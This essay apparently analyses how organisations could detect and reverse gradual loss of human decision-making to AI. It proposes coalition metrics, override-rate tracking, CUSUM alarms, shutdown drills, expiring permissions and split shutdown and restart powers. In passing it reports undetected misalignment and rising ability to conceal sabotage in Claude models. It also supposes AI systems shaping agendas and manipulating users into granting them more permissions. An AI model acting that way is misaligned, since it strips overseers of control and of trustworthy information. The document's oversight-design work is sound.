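This is a reasonable argument, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5, and the hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July showed that its audits could miss severe misalignment. Comparisons can also hide gradual change. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it said the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to its predecessor's. It had found increases in some areas, including the ability to conceal sabotage, but none large enough to affect its decision. If each new model were 8% riskier than the last and nobody objected, the tenth would be more than twice as risky as the starting point. The benefits agency's alarm had the same flaw. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem if the tests are accurate enough.

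In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi supported that February release but warned that Anthropic's process for making these decisions "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. The dispute over acceleration gives that warning some support.

None of these conclusions concerns how much work customers will hand over to the model. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model improved most on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, and it cost half as much as Fable 5. These are good reasons to delegate more, and a model can improve in these ways and cost less without coming near a threshold for weapons or AI research.

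Anthropic's conclusions don't imply that such delegation is safe, but a customer could easily read them that way. A manager at the benefits agency might write that the model could take over disability assessments because its developer had tested it and found its risk to be very low. The tests would not support that decision, because they looked for signs that the model might help to build a weapon, speed up AI research or pursue goals of its own. They did not cover what the manager needs to know, which is whether anyone at the agency will still be able to assess a claim in five years.

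## Measuring how much people still decide

Slow loss of control involves no break-in or failed test to alert people, so they can notice it only by comparing how much they decide now with how much they decided before. The benefits agency could check every year whether its staff can still assess a claim, but it would first have to decide what to count.

In April 2026, the American research organisation RAND published *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), which proposes what to count when measuring how much people still decide. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision, to track how AI changes the groups that decide. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) instead uses the theory to examine how people could collectively control AI.

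### Who can settle a decision

A coalition is any group of decision-makers. It is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else does. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Listing the minimal coalitions is enough to identify every decisive one because, as *Beyond Ability* (2026) explains, a larger group can do anything that a smaller group inside it can do.

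Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how the power to settle matters is spread among groups;
- the size of the minimal coalitions, or how few members are enough;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

Take a panel of five that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions. Now replace the people with AI systems one at a time:

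| Members of the panel | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 person, 4 AIs | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 AIs | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so their size doesn't show how much people still decide. Their composition changes quickly, since the first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. The third replacement matters most because it leaves only two people, who cannot pass or block anything on their own even if they agree, whereas three could do both. *Beyond Ability* calls this "full inability".

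The AIs have influence before that point. In a group of three people and two AIs, the AIs win whenever they vote alike and the people split two to one. If each vote is between two options and each person independently has an 80% chance of favouring the first, all three people agree in 52% of votes, and the AIs can decide the other 48% by voting alike.

In the table, each AI also counts as a separate member. But three copies of one model reading the same file would usually vote alike, which would make them in effect one member with three votes. That member would decide the outcome however the two remaining people voted, so the panel would have one minimal coalition instead of ten.

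In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest using this state as a reference point to monitor how far a group still is from irreversible loss. Taken literally, the description also fits a human dictator or a panel of five people that must be unanimous, so anyone who used it as a warning would have to check who belonged to the coalition.

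Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can erode people's agency. Disenfranchisement reduces the number of people who take part in a decision. If the panel shrank from five people to three, any two could settle a matter, and the change would be visible in the smaller coalitions even though they were all human. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a share of the decision, as in the table. In agenda control, AI shapes the options that reach the people who decide.

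Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider participation thresholds (minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions) for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the majority panel, requiring a person in every decisive coalition would allow two AI members but not three.

However, including people in every decisive coalition may give them only a veto. Suppose the panel of three people and two AIs needs four votes instead of three. Every decisive coalition then includes at least two people, but the three people cannot pass anything on their own, including a motion to remove the AIs. A threshold meant to keep delegation reversible should require that people can act without any AI's agreement.

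The rules may also change with circumstances. *AuthorityLens* (2026) applies minimal coalitions to systems of AI agents and works out the coalitions separately for each state of a system, because the participants, resources and permissions can differ. If two managers must approve a large payment during the day but an agent can approve it alone at night, a count based on the daytime rules would miss the agent's power.

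### When an AI chooses the options

Suppose all five members of the panel are people again, so all ten minimal coalitions are human. The panel has to reduce a backlog of disability claims. It could hire assessors, make provisional payments or let an AI decide more claims alone. Four of the five members would choose to hire assessors, but an AI drew up the shortlist and left that option out because it was slow and expensive. The panel debates the other two options and votes three to two to let the AI decide more claims.

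Counting coalitions would suggest that people were in full control. The AI need not have been scheming, since someone may have asked it for the cheapest options. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle of the three because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

A complete shortlist doesn't solve the problem if the AI also sets the order of the votes. Suppose the members rank the three options like this:

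- Two members prefer hiring, then payments, then the AI.
- Two prefer payments, then the AI, then hiring.
- One prefers the AI, then hiring, then payments.

Hiring beats payments by three votes to two, payments beat the AI by four to one, and the AI beats hiring by three to two. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option it considers last always wins, as long as everyone votes for what they prefer. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result without hiding anything.

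Human officials have always controlled agendas by drawing up shortlists for ministers and boards. But ministers can question an official or ask a rival department for its own list, and that second list would be less useful if both departments used the same model. An agency could test how much an AI's shortlist shapes decisions by having staff prepare their own list, without AI, for one decision in twenty, and recording how often the panel chose something the AI's list had omitted. Some omissions would be sensible, so the trend would be more informative than any one case.

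### Override rates and time to decide

Formal power is also a poor guide to who decides claims at the benefits agency. A clerk who can overrule any decision the AI makes is still decisive on every claim, so the coalition count stays entirely human through all forty handovers, even if the clerk stops using that power.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over. He thinks the trends matter most, because thousands or millions of reasonable delegations could add up to "a situation in which no human is really deciding anything".

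Time is probably the easiest of these to measure. A clerk who reviews 200 claims in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If the agency triples the load, the clerk has 42 seconds, which may be enough for a change of address but not for a disability assessment.

Override rates are harder to interpret. Let $e$ be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong and $d$ the share of those errors that clerks catch. If clerks never overrule a correct decision, the override rate is

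$$r = e \times d.$$

An override rate alone doesn't show how well people catch an AI's errors. If an AI is wrong on 2% of 10,000 claims and clerks catch every error, they override 200 decisions. If it is wrong on 10% and they catch one error in five, they also override 200, but they miss 800 errors. A falling rate may mean that the AI has improved or that the clerks have stopped checking. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring either because, as Green found, people also reject good advice.

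To tell good AI from inattentive clerks, the agency needs a separate estimate of $e$. Experienced assessors could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's answers. Another method is based on Boudreaux's own habit. He sets out his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If clerks recorded a decision before seeing the AI's, the agency would know how often they disagreed with it and how often they then switched to its decision. The clerks would also get some practice, though the agency would lose some of the time the AI saves.

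The scope of the AI's authority also needs careful interpretation, because not every use of AI reduces a person's agency. Boudreaux says that in many ways AI has increased his, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

### How reliance grows

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives one explanation of why people might override an AI assistant less often over time. A driver starts asking an assistant for directions and finds that it is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost control through what Oberman calls "the accumulated habit of not overruling".

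Oberman models this with an AI that can only give advice. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. Using the advice increases reliance by a share $\eta$ of whatever room is left, while a share $\delta$ of existing reliance fades:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 5% a month and $\delta$ is 2%. Someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 42% of the time after one year and 66% after three, and the rate eventually levels off at 71%. If the AI then stopped encouraging reliance, that rate would take nearly three years to halve. These values of $\eta$ and $\delta$ are invented, but they show how reliance can build up faster than it fades.

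In Oberman's model, $\eta$ depends on what the AI says, so flattering or engaging messages can raise it. An AI rewarded for approval in each exchange may therefore do best by building reliance, if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of his examples, the AI's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A limit on influence certified once, at deployment, cannot account for this. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on the AI's influence limits how much of their power people can lose. He also finds that resetting the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, though neither measure restores power that people have already lost.

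The model may exaggerate the loss for people who think about the advice they get, because it assumes that people either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway. It leaves out, for example, a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and then picks a third route. On the other hand, Oberman measures the loss against what the person could originally do alone and does not model how that ability fades with disuse.

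### Whether people could take decisions back

None of these figures shows whether people could reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore uses two separate quantities. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much influence people have at time $t$. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that they keep or regain meaningful influence, given that a hazardous process such as gradual delegation is under way.

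A record of who decides claims doesn't show how quickly an office could manage without its AI. Suppose two offices each let an AI decide 90% of their claims, and each would need 100 assessors to work without it. One has kept 50 assessors, who practise on old cases, and the other has kept five. If each assessor can train one recruit a year, and each recruit can then train others, the office with 50 will have 100 in a year, while the office with five will need more than four years.

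Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means maintaining expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation. Switching the AI off for an afternoon would show what staff can do without it today. To measure whether it could return the work to people, an organisation would also need to know how many people can train others, how long training takes, what it costs, and whether the supplier's contract allows the work to be taken back in stages.

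Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control might become irreversible. AIs that were in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions might be too costly and complicated. Only the last two reasons apply at the benefits agency. More assessors would help there, but would do little if the AIs could outvote everyone.

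### Shared knowledge that stops recovering

In the example of the two offices, even five assessors can eventually rebuild the profession. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe conditions in which a small remnant would not be enough. Their paper is a theoretical working paper without peer review, and its result depends on several assumptions:

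- A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, as well as knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
- Effort produces both kinds. A doctor who works out a difficult case also adds slightly to what the profession knows, but ignores that benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make.
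- AI gives advice about the particular case. In the basic version of the model, it adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep renewing it.

Let $X_t$ be the stock of general knowledge, measured by its precision, and let $A_t$ be what people's effort adds to it in period $t$. If $\Sigma^2$ is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + A_t} + \Sigma^2.$$

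Suppose $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1 and people add 5 in each period. A stock of 5 is then stable, because effort raises it to 10 and ageing brings it back to 5. If AI advice permanently halved what people add, the stock would fall from 5 to about 3.9 and settle there rather than collapse.

General knowledge makes it more worthwhile to study a particular case, so when the stock of general knowledge shrinks, people make less effort and the stock shrinks further. Whether this continues until nothing is left depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call elasticity. The dividing line in the model is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by about a third.

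The threshold of 4 comes from the case where very little knowledge is left. Maintaining a small stock of knowledge $X$ takes effort proportional to $X^2$, while people whose elasticity is $s$ make effort proportional to $X^{s/2}$. If $s$ is more than 4, their effort falls faster than the effort needed as $X$ shrinks.

When elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of knowledge, but any stock above zero grows or shrinks towards a stable level. When elasticity is above 4, there can be a tipping level. A society that starts above it keeps a large stock, while one that starts below it gradually loses all its knowledge. Greater accuracy raises the tipping level and lowers the stable level until they meet. If AI becomes even more accurate, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

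Better ways of pooling knowledge, such as public forums and professional networks, make collapse less likely. But once a pool is very large, each tenfold increase in its size raises the accuracy a society can tolerate by about the same amount.

The model doesn't establish which real professions have an elasticity above 4. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training makes effort less elastic, since medical students must study for years regardless of what AI can do. The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is also questionable. When they let AI produce some, the stock of knowledge can still fall, but not to zero. The knowledge AI adds would help patients but might do little for reversibility, because doctors who didn't understand the new treatments could not easily resume making the decisions themselves.

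In this model, AI only provides information, and people still make every decision. RAND's coalition count would therefore stay fully human even as the knowledge behind those decisions disappeared. An agency would need to track both the count and the knowledge. It would also need to know its profession's tipping level, if there is one, but nobody has measured that yet.

According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the policy that follows from the model would begin with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (AI that gives individual recommendations or acts on them) while people rebuilt shared knowledge above the tipping level. A permanent limit on the AI's accuracy would follow. Regulators would have to tell current patients that they were getting worse advice than was available, for the sake of patients decades later. Compulsory practice without AI might preserve some of the same knowledge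 with less harm to current patients.

### The data so far

Published data only partly measure how much people still decide. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million Claude conversations to see how often AI undermines users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It reports that the potential for disempowerment appears to be increasing. The study comes from one company examining its own product, and it does not measure institutional losses, such as a ministry losing its assessors. Anthropic's research-automation index is closer to a measure of delegation, but it covers only one company.

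Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for help. Another study found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies show that people contribute less to shared knowledge, which is one step in the model. They don't show that programmers or readers know less than they did.

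No government or large company seems to publish regular figures on how often its staff override AI. Most of the studies Green collected examine a particular tool at one point in time, so they can't show a trend. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. But audits timed to new models could miss decisions handed over between releases. The benefits agency could hand all forty kinds of decision to the same model, so an auditor would need to return every year, even if the software had not changed.

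## Redesigning switches, thresholds and pauses to cover both failures

An organisation that measures how much its people still decide also needs a rule for acting on the result, which it could attach to its existing emergency measures. A capability threshold could be paired with a count of small losses of control, a kill switch test could continue after the AI has stopped, and a pause could last until people are able to do the work again. The original safeguards would stay, because people still need them against sudden failure. Other industries have used some of the underlying methods for decades, but most of these additions are proposals or inferences when applied to slow loss of control to AI.

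### Thresholds that add up small losses

The benefits agency's alarm failed because it checked each handover separately. The simplest repair is to limit the total loss of skill since a fixed date. That works if the agency knows exactly how much skill staff lose with each handover, but in practice it would have only test scores, which vary from week to week. Staff might do badly because several people had flu or because the cases were unusually hard, so a manager couldn't tell from one low score whether skill had fallen.

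Factories have the same difficulty with machines that drift slightly out of adjustment. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total is too large to dismiss as chance. Let $y_i$ be how far result $i$ is below normal, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the random ups and downs). The running total $C$ starts at zero and changes with each new result:

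$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k).$$

The alarm goes off when the total $C$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each time stops ordinary bad luck from accumulating, and keeping the total from falling below zero prevents a run of good results from hiding a later decline. A common choice is $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

Suppose that every week the agency asks its staff to decide 100 old claims without the AI. Before the first handover, they get an average of 80 right in the time allowed, with a standard deviation of 4. Two handovers then lower their average to about 75.

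| Week | Score | Standard deviations below 80 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 77 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 73 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 76 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 74 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 75 | 1.25 | 4.50 |
| 8 | 72 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

No single score would trigger a fixed limit three standard deviations below normal, which factories often use. That limit would be 68, and the worst week is 72. But the CUSUM total passes 5 in week 8. The total also gives a rough estimate of the average drop. It has been above zero for seven weeks, so the estimate is $4 \times (0.5 + 6/7) \approx 5.4$ points, from 80 to about 74.6.

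A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the average number of results each method needs before its alarm goes off. The last column is for the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a related method that gives recent results more weight than old ones.

| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Fixed limit | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
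| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With weekly tests, a drop of one standard deviation would go unnoticed for about 44 weeks under the fixed limit but about 10 under CUSUM. CUSUM would also give fewer false alarms, about one every nine years instead of one every seven. The fixed limit detects large, sudden changes slightly sooner, so factories often run both, and an organisation worried about both kinds of loss of control could do the same. Running both would give a false alarm about every four years if the two methods' false alarms were independent. An organisation that wanted a single rule could use the EWMA, which at this setting is as quick as the fixed limit for a change of three standard deviations and almost as quick as CUSUM for a change of one.

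The agency's skill keeps falling rather than dropping once. If test scores fell by 3% with each handover, with no random variation, the CUSUM total would pass 5 soon after the third handover, but the score would not fall below 68 until the sixth.

Very small changes are still hard to catch. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a post from the statistics software company JMP, shows that detecting a change of a quarter of a standard deviation takes on average 281 results with the fixed limit and 139 with CUSUM. At one test a week, even CUSUM would take more than two and a half years. A smaller $k$ would help, but according to a university lecture, *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), it also makes the chart slower to react to large changes. The lecture gives the best $k$ as half the change that people want to detect, so somebody has to decide in advance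 how small a loss is worth catching.

### A baseline that keeps moving

All these figures depend on a known normal level that was stable before the change. Organizations that delegate work to AI rarely have such a baseline. By the time an agency starts testing, its staff may have relied on AI for years, so their "normal" score may already be low. The work also changes. If the AI takes the easy claims and leaves the hard ones, staff may get fewer right without having lost any skill.

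If the agency updated its baseline every year, it would accept each year's loss as normal. Suppose it lost 4% of its remaining ability each year, and its alarm went off only at a 5% drop from the baseline. The alarm would never go off, and after 15 years the agency would have 54% of its ability left. It would be safer to keep the original baseline and let only an outside body change it.

CUSUM is also better suited to detecting unplanned side effects, such as a loss of skill, than to tracking deliberate delegation. A chart of how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads would have set off an alarm almost immediately in 2026, but the managers already knew they were using Claude more. Managers choose how much work to hand over, and they can enforce that choice with a simple limit on the total.

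Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the share of humans in decision-making groups as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security. Applying CUSUM to that share, or to tests of skill, is an inference from its use in factories.

False alarms would become a burden if many organisations did this. If 1,000 public offices each ran a weekly CUSUM chart, about two would have a false alarm in any given week even if nobody had lost any skill. Stix and colleagues worry that people who treat lesser problems as loss of control could be "crying wolf" and make others sceptical of the real threat. An alarm for slow loss of control should therefore trigger a modest response. The agency could stop handing over new kinds of decision while someone investigates, and leave the existing system running.

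But managers can easily ignore a modest alarm. If the chart triggered an alarm just after the third handover, the agency would still have 91% of its ability. If managers then discussed the alarm for a year while handovers continued, that would fall to 67%. The freeze on new handovers should therefore start automatically, and managers should have to explain publicly why they want to lift it. They could still evade the freeze by calling the next handover a software upgrade.

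### Shutdown drills

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Stopping a refinery means losing production, but it is usually the safe choice. When a benefits agency stops, people go without money. Officials who plan a shutdown therefore need to know both whether the AI has stopped and whether the organisation can cope.

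A drill could answer both questions. The agency would switch the AI off for one office or one kind of decision, confirm that it had stopped, and count how many claims staff decided correctly and on time. It would then measure the recovery time, which is the time staff need to restore an acceptable level of service without the AI. A drill would rarely last until service had recovered, so the agency would have to estimate the remaining time from its capacity to train people.

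Suppose that an acceptable level is 90% of the old caseload and that each assessor can train one recruit a year, so ability doubles annually. If staff can now handle a share $a$ of the caseload, with $a$ below 90%, the recovery time in years is

$$T = \log_2\left(\frac{0.9}{a}\right).$$

At 60% of its ability, the agency would need seven months to recover, and at 30% it would need 19. A rule that recovery must take no more than six months would stop the agency after fourteen handovers, because the fifteenth would leave it with 63% of its ability. The rule would work as a cumulative trigger based on reversibility. Training would probably take longer than these estimates, since assessors teaching recruits have less time for claims.

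The same drill would improve preparation for a sudden failure. Staff would learn whether the switch works and whom to call, and the official weighing the disruption of a shutdown against the danger would have a recent estimate of that disruption instead of a guess. If practice kept more people able to do the work, a shutdown would also be less disruptive.

Drills cause little delay at first but much longer delays later. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 claims a day and runs a five-day drill across all its offices. After the first handover, staff could decide 970 claims a day and would end the drill with a backlog of 150. If the AI could process 200 extra claims a day when it came back, it would clear that backlog within a day. After the fortieth handover, the same drill would leave a backlog of 3,500, which would take three and a half weeks to clear. Managers would therefore have the most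 reason to cancel the drill when its result mattered most. They could limit the harm by testing one office at a time, or by having staff decide a sample of claims without seeing the AI's answers while the AI's decisions still took effect. Testing a sample would measure skill without delaying payments, but it would not show whether the office could handle the full volume of claims.

Aviation offers a precedent for regular practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Airlines could follow this advice during ordinary flights, without waiting for an emergency or taking the aircraft out of service.

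The evidence on which skills need practice is mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. How well they retained these skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was on.

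Disability assessment is more like tracking a position than holding a steady course, so the agency shouldn't assume that its staff will remember how to do it. But the study is small and did not test drills. It supports giving people regular work that requires judgement, though it doesn't show how often an assessor would have to practise.

Drills would be one way to run the reversibility test that Moon and Boudreaux recommend. If an agency's budget depended on the result, managers would have reason to cheat. They might bring in retired assessors for the week of the drill, or train a few people to do well on the test cases while everyone else forgot how to do the work. Inspectors could make this harder by arriving unannounced, choosing staff at random and using claims that nobody at the agency had seen.

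### The price of staying in practice

A public agency can keep spare assessors if the government pays for them. A company whose rivals do not keep any may lose its customers. Suppose an AI can handle a case for $1 and a person for $20. A company that gives 5% of its cases to people, to keep them in practice, pays an average of

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 20 = \$1.95$$

per case, almost twice as much as a rival that uses only AI. If a person cost only $2, the same amount of practice would raise the average to $1.05. Keeping people in practice therefore costs most in the work that companies have the strongest reasons to delegate.

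A law could require every company in a market to keep some people in practice at the work its AI does, much as banks have to hold reserves. Domestic rivals would bear the same cost, although foreign ones might not. This would make sense for hospitals or power grids, where people would suffer if the service stopped. It would be hard to justify for a company that uses AI to write advertisements, because its customers could go elsewhere.

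### Permissions that expire

A pause starts only when somebody decides to stop, whereas under an expiring permission the AI loses its authority on a set date unless somebody decides to renew it. Driving licences and websites' digital certificates work this way. Stix and colleagues advise weighing each permission against the loss of oversight. With an expiry date, an organisation would have to repeat that assessment later, when experienced staff might have left and the original reasons might no longer apply.

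Barrett and colleagues recommend two other routine checks from safety engineering: audits to find decay in controls that still appear to work, and management-of-change procedures to find weaknesses that a proposed change might introduce. They consider the absence of these checks a warning sign. Expiry dates would complement the checks by giving the agency a deadline for acting on its auditors' findings.

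At the benefits agency, each of the forty permissions might last two years. To renew one, managers would have to show from the latest drill that staff could take the work back within six months. If they considered each renewal separately, they could make the same mistake as before, because each would have a good reason behind it. Reviewing all the permissions together once a year would be better, with different expiry dates so that a refusal did not stop everything at once.

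An expiry date would not help if managers decided too late whether to renew the AI's permissions. An agency whose staff can handle only 30 of every 100 claims will renew them whatever the drill shows, for the same reason that the minister left a flawed system running. Managers would need to decide a year or more before the expiry date to leave time to train assessors. If they still had too few when the date came, they could let the AI continue its existing work, give it nothing new, and return decisions to staff in stages.

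Renewal could also become a formality. Forty permissions with two-year terms would mean about twenty renewals a year, and a busy committee might sign them all. The committee would be even less likely to object if the AI drafted the case for renewing its own permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. Someone outside the department that benefits from the AI should prepare the case, without the AI's help.

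### What to require before a restart

After the 2026 pauses, the AI companies restarted training mainly because they had made technical repairs and strengthened monitoring. A broader restart condition would also require them to find out why nobody had prevented the fault and whether people could cope if the system had to stop again. Anthropic's April freeze partly tested this approach, because the company kept its training environments unchanged while staff rebuilt the process for reviewing them.

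If the agency fixed only the security flaw, it would make the mistake that Leveson warns investigators about, and might restart with other weaknesses still in place. Before restarting, it could require that:

- an outside tester has confirmed that the flaw is gone;
- managers have found out why nobody noticed it earlier, and have corrected the cause;
- staff can pay the most urgent claims for at least two weeks without the AI;
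- monitoring will be more sensitive than usual for the next few months.

Quality engineers already have a method for the extra monitoring. After restarting a process, they can set the CUSUM total at half its limit instead of zero, in case the repair did not work. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation change from 10.4 results to 6.35. False alarms become only slightly more common, going from one every 465 results to one every 430.

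The requirement about staff could do harm if regulators applied it too strictly. Suppose they required the agency to be able to handle 90% of claims without the AI before turning it back on. The agency would need about 19 months to train enough people, and claimants would go without money in the meantime even though the flaw had been fixed. It would be better to let the AI return to its existing work once the repair was complete and the most urgent claims were covered, and to require the agency to reach the 90% level before it gave the AI any more work.

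### Separate rules for stopping, restarting and expanding

A few people need to be able to stop an AI quickly to protect against sudden failure, but many people need to keep a say in how organisations use it to protect against slow loss of control. If the same group had to approve every decision by the same majority, one of these aims would suffer. The conflict is smaller if a few people can stop the AI while a larger group decides whether to restart it or give it more work.

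Suppose five officials can order a shutdown. In a real emergency, there is an 80% chance that each of them answers in time and agrees to stop the AI. In a false alarm, there is a 10% chance that each wrongly wants to stop it. If they decide independently, the results depend heavily on how many of them have to agree:

| Officials who must agree | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of stopping in a false alarm |
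|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

If every official had to agree, the switch would be useless in most emergencies. Requiring only two to agree would keep it reliable and prevent most mistaken shutdowns. The percentages are invented, and real officials would not decide independently. They might all believe the same false report, or a network failure might make them all unreachable.

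A restart could then require a larger majority and an independent check of the repair. An expansion could require approval from a legislature or another body that represents the people affected, since a decision such as whether an AI should assess disability claims can usually wait a few months without harm. H.R. 9917 separates these powers only partly, because the Secretary who orders a shutdown also hears the company's first petition against it, and the bill does not regulate how much work customers hand over to AI. The idea of splitting the powers further is inferred from problems with the existing proposals, and its effects on AI are untested.

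This arrangement works only if an unnecessary shutdown does less harm than a missed one. If a hospital has nobody who can do its AI's work, two officials who shut the AI down on a false alarm could kill patients. The officials would probably become reluctant to use their power, and a rule that let them act quickly would make little difference. The hospital would need working backups before a low bar for shutdowns became safe.

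A high bar for restarting also gives power to anyone who wants the system to stay off. If four of the five officials had to approve a restart, two could block it and demand something in return. An automatic restart after a month would remove that leverage, but it would turn a dangerous AI back on if the investigators hadn't finished. A court could settle some of these disputes, though it would need technical advice it could trust.

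Some emergencies would unfold too fast for even two people to respond. OpenAI's Control Room acts within 35 seconds, but deciding to use it could take much longer. Organisations could let software order a temporary stop and allow only people to restart the AI. This would delegate one more decision to a machine, but people could easily reverse it as long as the AI's work could wait.

Another weakness of a separate rule for expansion is that much delegation happens without anybody proposing it. If clerks have to review more claims in the same time, the AI gains influence even though its formal permissions stay the same, and no committee would receive a request to approve. To catch this, the definition of expansion would have to include changes in working practice, such as the time staff spend on each case, and somebody would have to keep measuring them.
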